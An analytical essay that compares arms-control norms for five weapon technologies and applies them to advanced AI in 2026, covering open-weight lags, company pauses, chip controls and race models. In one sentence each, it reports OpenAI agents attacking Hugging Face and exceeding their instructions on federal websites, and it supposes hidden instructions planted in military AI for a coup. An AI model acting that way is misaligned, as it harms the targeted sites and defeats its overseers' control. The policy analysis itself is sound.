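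Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis have also argued that a cyber attack can replace a more dangerous kind of attack. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes and American forces attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Stuxnet may similarly have postponed a bombing raid on Natanz, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

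## The five technologies compared

Norms now restrain most holders of gas, nuclear weapons and biological weapons most of the time, but there are no norms as effective for armed drones and cyber operations. The number of countries that held each weapon when it was first used does not explain the difference.

The last three columns of the table show how well each technology's norm meets the three tests of durability. For the first three technologies, this is the norm against use. For drones, it is the limits on exports and on killing people outside war zones. For cyber operations, it is the UN rule against damaging another country's critical infrastructure.

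| Technology | Holders at first use | Could the victim reply in kind? | First limit agreed | Who pushed for it | New holders | War where a breach would pay | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | One, for lethal gas (1915) | Not for five months | Ban on gas shells, 1899 | Russia | Mixed | Mixed | Passed since 1925 |
| Nuclear weapons | One (1945) | No | Partial test ban, 1963 | Protesters and states without the bomb | Passed | Passed, doubtfully | Untested |
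| Biological weapons | Two or more (1940) | No | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | The United States for gas; delegates added germs | Passed | Failed in China, hardly tested since | Passed, but few knew of it |
| Armed drones | One, perhaps two (2001) | No | Export controls, 1987 | Seven governments | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Cyber operations | Many (2007) | Perhaps | Eleven UN norms, 2015 | Russia, then a group of twenty experts | Unclear | Failed | Passed in words, failed in conduct |

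### The doubtful entries

Only Germany could release lethal gas on a large scale in April 1915, but France already had tear gas, so there were at least two holders under a looser definition. The two "mixed" grades reflect the Second World War, when armies with gas mostly did not use it against each other, and the 1980s, when Iraq acquired gas and soon used it. The pass for surviving violations applies to the norm that followed the 1925 Protocol, not to the 1899 ban, which failed that test within months.

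The nuclear powers have never signed a treaty among themselves against using the bomb, so the test ban is counted here as their first limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 came earlier, but it kept weapons off a continent where they had little military value. The nuclear norm's pass in the war column is generous, because no war since 1945 has clearly combined a strong need for the bomb with little risk of retaliation. If that entry is changed to "untested", the nuclear norm has passed one test and has not been put to the other two. The gas norm then has the better-tested record, despite its breaches.

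The Soviet Union and Britain both had biological programmes before Japan dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns in 1940. If neither had a usable weapon yet, Japan was the only country that held one at the time. The assessment also depends on which norm is considered. The norm against possessing biological weapons has fared much worse than the norm against using them, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

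Israel may have had armed drones before the first American strike in 2001, in which case there were already two holders. The 1987 export controls mainly covered missiles. The first agreement specifically on armed drones was the 2016 declaration. If that counts as the first limit, it came fifteen years after first use, and the main user proposed it.

The cyber row begins with the attacks on Estonia, which almost any government or criminal gang could have carried out. Estonia could have retaliated in kind if it had been sure who was responsible. If the row began with Stuxnet instead, it would show only a few initial holders and a delay of about two years before Iran responded. This change matters more than the others because no technology in the table would then have started out diffuse, leaving no precedent for or against spreading a dangerous technology early.

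Small changes like these can reverse the pattern. In the table, two of the three technologies that began with a single holder (gas and nuclear weapons, but not drones) now have a lasting norm, compared with one of the other two. If Israel had armed drones in 2001, drones would move to the other group. Both single-holder technologies would then have a lasting norm, compared with one of the other three, which looks like good evidence for concentration. If drones still count as starting with a single holder but gas is judged by the 1899 ban, only one of the three single-holder technologies has a lasting norm, compared with one of the other two, which slightly favours diffusion.

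### What makes a weapon controllable

Several scholars have looked for features that make some weapons easier to limit than others. Scharre and Lamberth summarise six that Sean Watts identified: a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how far it upsets the existing order, and its notoriety.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight traits of successful bans. Four describe the weapon, which may be needlessly cruel, impossible to confine to soldiers, ineffective, or replaceable by another weapon. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, and if an earlier rule already exists. The last two traits are public concern and commitment from enough states, including those that make or use the weapon. Crootof gives some traits more weight than others. Campaigners call almost every weapon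 needlessly cruel, and the claim does little for a ban's chances. Most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, unique.

Scharre and Lamberth sort similar factors under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Governments find a limit desirable when the weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. A limit is feasible when it is clear, governments can keep to it and check that others do, and few countries need to agree.

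Lamberth and Scharre argue that a weapon becomes harder to control as it spreads, since any agreement then needs the consent of more governments. They class two Cold War treaties between the superpowers, on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, as successes that collapsed in a multipolar world.

Two older cases, crossbows in Europe and guns in Japan, fit the claim well. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least against Christians, but armies everywhere in Europe could get crossbows and ignored the bans. In Japan, the Tokugawa government moved all gunsmiths to one city in 1607, paid them salaries whether they made guns or not, and ordered very few. Guns almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853, when Japan's coastal cannon were more than two centuries old. Japan's restraint lasted because one government controlled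 the workshops and no armed rival tested it, though it was closer to domestic gun control than to a norm among states.

Chemical weapons are the main exception. Many countries could make them by the late 1980s, yet governments then agreed on the strictest ban of all. Russia and the United States owned nearly all the declared stock, which helped. Apparently, a weapon that many countries can make can still be controlled, provided that a few countries hold most of it and want to get rid of it.

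### Six rival explanations

Military usefulness is a better predictor of which weapons governments keep than of which ones they use. Governments gave up biological weapons, which looked useless to the Americans, and kept nuclear weapons. They also went on using drones and cyber operations, which worked. But usefulness alone does not explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons, the most powerful of these, since 1945, unless they are useful only as a threat. Crootof treats gas as another exception because its ban is still among the more effective ones even though gas has proved useful in many situations.

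Whether a state has a substitute for a weapon helps explain whether it breaks the rules. The United States could renounce biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and chemical weapons because it had just beaten Iraq without using them. Iraq and Syria had no comparable alternative when their wars were going badly. Drones fit this pattern less well. Crewed aircraft could have carried out many of the same strikes, but governments preferred drones because they put no pilot at risk.

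All five technologies fit the idea that norms need a clear line. Bans on gas, germs and nuclear weapons are easy to understand. A missile fired from a drone does the same damage as one fired from a crewed aircraft, so the argument over drones was about targets and places, which are harder to define. There is no clear line between cyber attacks and spying. Scharre and Lamberth find that elsewhere, too, complete bans have mostly held, while rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others broke down in wartime.

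However, a clear line may be a result of the norm as well as a cause of it. Dulles spent years trying to blur the line around nuclear weapons, and it survived partly because so many people already objected to crossing it. Crootof notes a similar effect with biological weapons, which military manuals now tend to describe as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty.

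How easily compliance can be checked explains which written agreements states make better than it explains how they behave. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined whether outsiders can tell the military version of each of 24 technologies from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because inspections then reveal more than the inspector came to check. Someone counting battleships in a busy shipyard will also see the other work being done there.

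Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and have many uses, which puts them in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where almost no agreements have emerged. Nuclear technology is also hard to tell apart from its civilian counterpart, but it has few uses, so governments could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. This explanation matches the table for all three technologies, but it doesn't fully account for germ weapons. Their possession is very hard to check, and the Soviet Union cheated, yet the norm against using them has held without inspectors.

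Earlier stigma separates the five technologies almost as well as a clear line does. People applied an ancient horror of poison to gas and germs, and some of it to nuclear weapons once they learned about fallout. Drones and computer programs had no such stigma. But an earlier rule has little effect once a weapon becomes more valuable. Crootof points out that governments were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons and far less willing after the aeroplane was invented.

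Legro used military culture to explain restraint in the Second World War. His explanation works best for gas, because many officers disliked using it, and worst for nuclear weapons. The American air force built its war plans around the atomic bomb, and civilian presidents kept the air force from using one.

### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers, which are not in the table, offer a check on these explanations. In 1995, when such weapons were in development but nobody had deployed them, governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties and no recorded violations, and Crootof thought it might be the most successful weapons ban ever.

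In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) explains why governments found this ban easy to accept. They understood what the weapon did and what they were giving up. They could still use lasers to aim weapons, even if this accidentally blinded someone, and to dazzle people temporarily, as American troops did in Iraq. The protocol even permits lasers meant to kill, a distinction that Crootof calls morally bizarre.

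The laser case supports the explanations based on substitutes and a clear line. It counts against the idea that a ban must be easy to check, because the protocol depends on the intent of a laser's designers, which an outside observer cannot see. It also shows that a ban made before deployment can work at once, though the gas ban of 1899 did not.

But the laser ban has never faced a hard test. No army is known to have needed a blinding laser badly enough to break the ban, so this may be what Oye called Harmony, in which nobody is tempted to cheat. The ban also doesn't help decide between concentrated and diffuse possession, because it came before any army fielded the weapon.

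### When inspection itself is dangerous

Rival governments could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections are what prevent such agreements, because a visit that shows a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

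Their model has one country that may arm in secret and another that wants to monitor it. The monitor needs a minimum chance of detecting a violation, or the other country will gain by cheating. This minimum is higher when a secret programme could succeed faster or would bring more power. The inspected country can allow access only up to the point where its rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. This maximum is lower when more secrets lie near the weapons. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the maximum access gives the monitor at least its minimum chance of detection. Suppose the monitor needs a 60 per cent chance, but the inspected country can safely allow only enough access for a 40 per cent chance. No level of access would then be acceptable to both countries, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

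The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitor would see any violation as it happened and would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty throughout the Cold War, and estimate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. They chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so it is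 less certain how often the same problem blocked agreements elsewhere.

Uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible, according to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's introduction to Vaynman's 2026 book. Soviet acceptance of short-notice chemical weapons inspections under Gorbachev would fit this pattern.

This argument gives supporters of concentration a second reason to worry about spread, besides the number of parties. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that it is harder to combine monitoring with security when nuclear forces are small. A country with thousands of warheads can let inspectors see some of them, whereas one with twenty may lose its whole deterrent if a rival learns where they are, and most new holders start with few. But the theory is about limits on building and keeping weapons, and inspectors are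 not needed to confirm that a government has not used an atomic bomb.

### Why the record cannot prove cause

Five cases are too few to show which of six explanations is right. If all six were worthless and matched each outcome in the table only by a coin toss, each would have a 6/32 chance of matching at least four of the five outcomes. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is 1 − (26/32)⁶, or 71 per cent. The real chance of a spurious match is probably higher, because anyone judging the fit already knows how each case turned out.

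Even the outcomes are open to dispute. Crootof asks whether a ban succeeds when many states join, when the main producers join, when members obey, or when the weapon becomes disreputable everywhere. By 2015 the land-mine treaty had 161 parties and had greatly reduced the use of mines, but China, Russia and the United States had not joined.

The five cases also influenced one another. The Geneva Protocol covered germs because its negotiators were already banning gas. Opponents of nuclear testing compared fallout to poison. To slow the spread of nuclear missiles, governments wrote export controls that also covered large drones. The United States appears in every row, as a user, a negotiator or both. The table therefore provides less evidence than five independent cases would.

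Another difficulty is that states with a weapon partly choose who else gets it. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to share nuclear weapons because the weapons were so dangerous, and the same danger made everyone reluctant to use them. China and Turkey sold armed drones because a few more seemed tolerable. If a weapon's danger leads to both tight control and restraint, the two will occur together even if neither causes the other.

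Restraint can also keep the number of holders small. There are far fewer nuclear powers today than Kennedy feared, partly because most governments accepted a norm against acquiring the bomb. Someone who looked only at the present might conclude that the small number of holders had produced the norm. Counting holders at first use avoids this mistake, but it leaves out everything that happened later, including the decades in which the nuclear taboo formed.

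Comparisons within a single war avoid some of these problems. Japan's different treatment of Chinese and American troops is fairly good evidence that the enemy's ability to retaliate matters. But the number of holders worldwide did not vary, so the comparison cannot show whether that number matters too.

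## Advanced AI in 2026: who holds it and what restraint they accept

Whether advanced AI has a few holders or a great many depends on how recent a model counts as advanced. In early December 2026 the strongest models on sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amazon and several Chinese companies publish open-weight models that would have led the field earlier in the year. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the beginning of September, scored higher on one common index than any earlier model on sale, and by 4 November anyone could download a model that matched its score.

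The model that matched it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures such delays from the day a proprietary model on sale first reached a given score to the day the weights (trained parameters) of a model with the same score became public. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the release months of the older models.

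| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

Release-day figures understate how far behind the open models are now, because each model's lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because some developers tuned their models to the public questions. Raschka adds that companies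 may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lead is probably longer than the table suggests.

Even ten months is short compared with the earlier cases. Germany's lead in mustard gas lasted fourteen months and the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

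### Weights, rented access and chips

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it in secret and retrain it to remove whatever safeguards its developer built in, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Running the model still requires hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and storing them at one byte each would fill fourteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, not counting the extra memory needed to run it. A company or a criminal gang could rent that many chips, but few people own that many.

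Most users of the strongest models have neither the weights nor the chips to run them. They send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can read the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. If everyone who can use a model in this way counts as a holder, possession is already diffuse, but three companies could cut off most of these users in an afternoon. Truman had similar control over the atomic bomb when he let the armed forces have weapons only on his order, but the custodian of an AI model is a company, and governments are among its customers.

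Chips largely determine who can train the next model and how many copies of current models they can run. Chips are more like uranium than software, because few companies can make the best ones and a government can stop them at a border. But their owners can rent them to users abroad, and Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Moonshot owns excellent weights but depends partly on hardware that the United States can withhold.

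### Restricted release

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for general use. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

The time available for repairs depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows where to look. Even so, the result suggests that restricting a model's release protects people only for months, and only if somebody installs repairs in that time.

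### Anthropic's delay

In September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety had not improved enough by then. Rojas (*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Gangwar (*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026) reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

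The training delay will probably change little outside Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has stopped one training run, but the research that will improve later runs continues.

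The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it keeps the company from using its best model for research. If Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, the group expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The delay grows because each new model brings another wait. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and the group would prefer a complete pause.

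Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial, and it may be for Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a rival could make a lot of progress in six weeks. A company that delays can therefore lose much of its lead while hardly slowing the field. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a share price can move for many reasons in a single day.

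Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his success in promoting norms, but one recent practice has spread. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. A White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November. Admitting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so we cannot tell from this whether rivals would copy a delay.

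### OpenAI's pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI stopped training its newest models twice in three months. The first pause, in July, followed an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI was reacting to its own models rather than to a threat from a rival, so fear of retaliation, which explains much of the restraint on gas, had little to do with either pause.

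In November OpenAI proposed limits for all AI companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised the idea first, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took it up in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. This creates the same temptation to cheat as in the prisoner's dilemma.

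OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. This measure lacks the clear line that helped the bans on gas and germ weapons, because no particular score marks an obvious change in a model.

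Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. For now, the proposal is an invitation to negotiate, with no specific rules for other companies to follow.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot was less able than Anthropic to safeguard its model after release. A company that rents out access can add filters later, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without filters, so any safeguard has to be in the weights themselves.

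Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company still said the model rivalled the best American ones at coding. Writing software and attacking it draw on many of the same skills, so the model probably kept much of its ability to hack.

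Someone with the weights and suitable data could probably retrain the model to recover some of its lost hacking ability. Still, Moonshot made its product worse at something customers might have paid for, and nobody is known to have forced it to. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, places the decision in the context of growing fear of AI-powered hacking. Moonshot may have shared that fear, or it may have wanted to avoid trouble with governments. Moonshot is a follower in a crowded field, so people who expect only leaders to hold back would not have predicted its restraint. That restraint was also partial, since the company removed some of a dangerous ability and released the rest to everybody.

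### Chips as a non-transfer rule

The American government has done more to limit who gets chips than to limit what its own companies build with them. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of open ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. One of its objections was that the rule gave dozens of countries second-class status, which is similar to India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it refused to join.

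Trump then loosened the limits on China too, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a rule addressing the renting of chips abroad took effect. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

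Chips should be easier to control than drones were, because a buyer turned away by Nvidia has few comparable sellers to try. But US policy has changed direction three times in two years, which makes it hard for other countries to treat the controls as a settled norm. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington also considered banning open-weight models that summer but decided against it. The United States therefore restricts the hardware a Chinese company would need to train a model, but lets any American company give it a trained model.

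### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their meeting in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei praised. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a communications link, after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their arsenals years later.

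Trump gave little sign of wanting limits on AI. After the meeting he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and meant to stay there. A government with that view has something to lose from a mutual slowdown. China would have to wonder whether the terms were meant to preserve an American lead, as Stalin did about Baruch's plan.

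### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic also asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems.

The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

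The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is partly right, because no army wants a supplier that could change or withdraw a system during a war. But the same ability lets a developer stop criminals from misusing a model, and is the main advantage of renting out access over publishing weights. Other companies can also see from the designation that setting conditions on military use can be expensive. If the Pentagon dislikes one supplier's conditions, it can look for a more accommodating company or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer has no control over it.

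## The case for concentrating AI and the case for spreading it

People who want advanced AI in few hands disagree about how few holders there should be and who they should be. The most aggressive American proposal is a single national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) before China does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a milder version, a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. The partnership would have priority access to the best chips, and in a later phase it could reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power, add bureaucracy and narrow the range of methods developers try. It also notes that rising costs may leave only a few developers anyway.

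Other proposals would share control. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three of them. An international body could hold the only leading AI, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy. A club of great powers could keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, deny it to everyone else and share its economic benefits, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Or all countries could accept limits on what they develop, with inspections to check compliance. The three authors think it is too early to say which would work best.

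In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a monopoly on AI. They expect the United States and China to remain rivals, each able to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Both would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. This is an argument for a small group of holders with a strong norm against transferring the technology.

### Can a few holders watch one another?

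Supporters of a club assume that a few holders can watch one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that violations are easier to trace when there are few suspects, and that spies can focus on fewer targets. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home.

The Soviet germ programme is a reason not to rely on this. The United States missed the programme's true size for years, although it had only one serious rival to watch. Large AI data centres are easier to find than a vaccine plant that also makes anthrax, but satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

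Past attempts to deny weapons to others suggest that AI chips may be easier to control than model weights. Nuclear powers kept the bomb from most countries, but drone suppliers undercut one another and the NSA lost control of its hacking tools. Chips are more like the bomb in this respect, and weights are more like the NSA's tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping weights from a determined superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for keeping weights from terrorists, and want an international ban on publishing any model that matches an expert virologist.

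Making the major powers limit themselves would be harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They consider three apparent exceptions. Governments that gave up germ weapons had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The 1967 treaty on outer space banned weapons in orbit that few people thought useful. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once those systems looked more promising.

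Chemical weapons fit the claim too, since the United States renounced them after beating Iraq without them. The limits on battleships between the world wars come closer to a counterexample, but they only capped numbers, and navies could spend the money on cruisers and aircraft carriers. The claim is also hard to disprove, because a weapon that governments have given up always looks replaceable afterwards. Still, the claim suggests that limits on AI will be hard to achieve, because AI could improve almost every other weapon and has no obvious substitute.

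A club would therefore be easier to form than a system of limits, because its members would give up little. But they might still race one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a surprise attack and retaliate, another warhead added little, so they could agree to stop building more. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point, where further improvements add little. If each improvement remains valuable, keeping newcomers out will not stop the members from taking risks.

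Reciprocity might also fail inside a club, because one violation with a sufficiently powerful AI could leave the victim unable to retaliate. In the repeated game described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, suppose that the victim can retaliate only with probability r, and that otherwise the violator gets 5 in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice only if r multiplied by d, the weight on the future, is at least 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.5 when r is 1, as before, and at least 0.83 when r is 0.6. If r is below 0.5, violating the agreement is the better choice however much a holder values the future.

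### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for monopoly would fail because rivals would sabotage it. Rivals would have reason to act early, since a superintelligence would put them at the mercy of the country that built it, or endanger them if that country lost control of it. They could blackmail an engineer into spoiling a training run, hack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

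The precedents are weaker than this suggests. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Israel and the United States later bombed the plant that housed them, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet atomic programme in the 1940s, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the US government seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither programme. Stuxnet also slowed Iran only a little, so it offers little reassurance to a country relying on sabotage to prevent its own defeat.

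Sabotage is also hard to time. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, when the evidence is still uncertain. A government that waits for proof may be too late, but acting early risks destroying a data centre that was only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and letting AI systems carry out inspections. An AI inspector could report only whether a site complied. That would solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspections also expose military secrets, but only if both sides trusted the inspector.

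### More teams, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical argument for having fewer developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

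Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ on average. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has added a risk of ε, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises when skill matters more.

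The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Range of skill (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's skill | 5 | 0% | 0% |
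| Its own skill | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 5 | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make things worse. They help slightly when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only unskilled teams cut corners, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

When everyone's skill is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead leaves little room for caution. AI companies in 2026 are uncomfortably close to this situation, because they publish test scores and Amodei puts the leading American ones within a few months of one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap on AI capability could make this worse by keeping many competitors close together, each able to win by cheating. OpenAI's proposed limits would face this problem unless somebody could detect violations quickly.

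In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's skill are never less safe than teams that know more, although knowing only your own skill can be worse than knowing everyone's. The model therefore does not support the common argument that secrecy causes races. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent the trust that would reduce enmity, and the atomic negotiations of 1946 fit that concern. Secrecy also may not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying at Los Alamos. Ord concludes that even security as good as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind.

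The model's assumptions also favour a single developer. In the model, disasters happen only because teams cut corners to win, so a team with no rivals would have no reason to cut any. Any AI that works counts as a success, whatever its owner does with it.

### A ruler who needs no soldiers

People who fear concentration worry mainly about what the owner of the AI would do with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could let a small group seize a state or keep control of one. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. If AI systems loyal to the dictator did their work, that check would disappear. Insiders could also hide instructions in military AI and use them in a coup.

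The history of weapons suggests that needing other people's consent is a real check on leaders. Hitler dropped the idea of gassing the Soviet army when none of the officers present supported it. Horowitz and colleagues feared that drones would weaken this check, and fully automated forces would require the consent of even fewer people.

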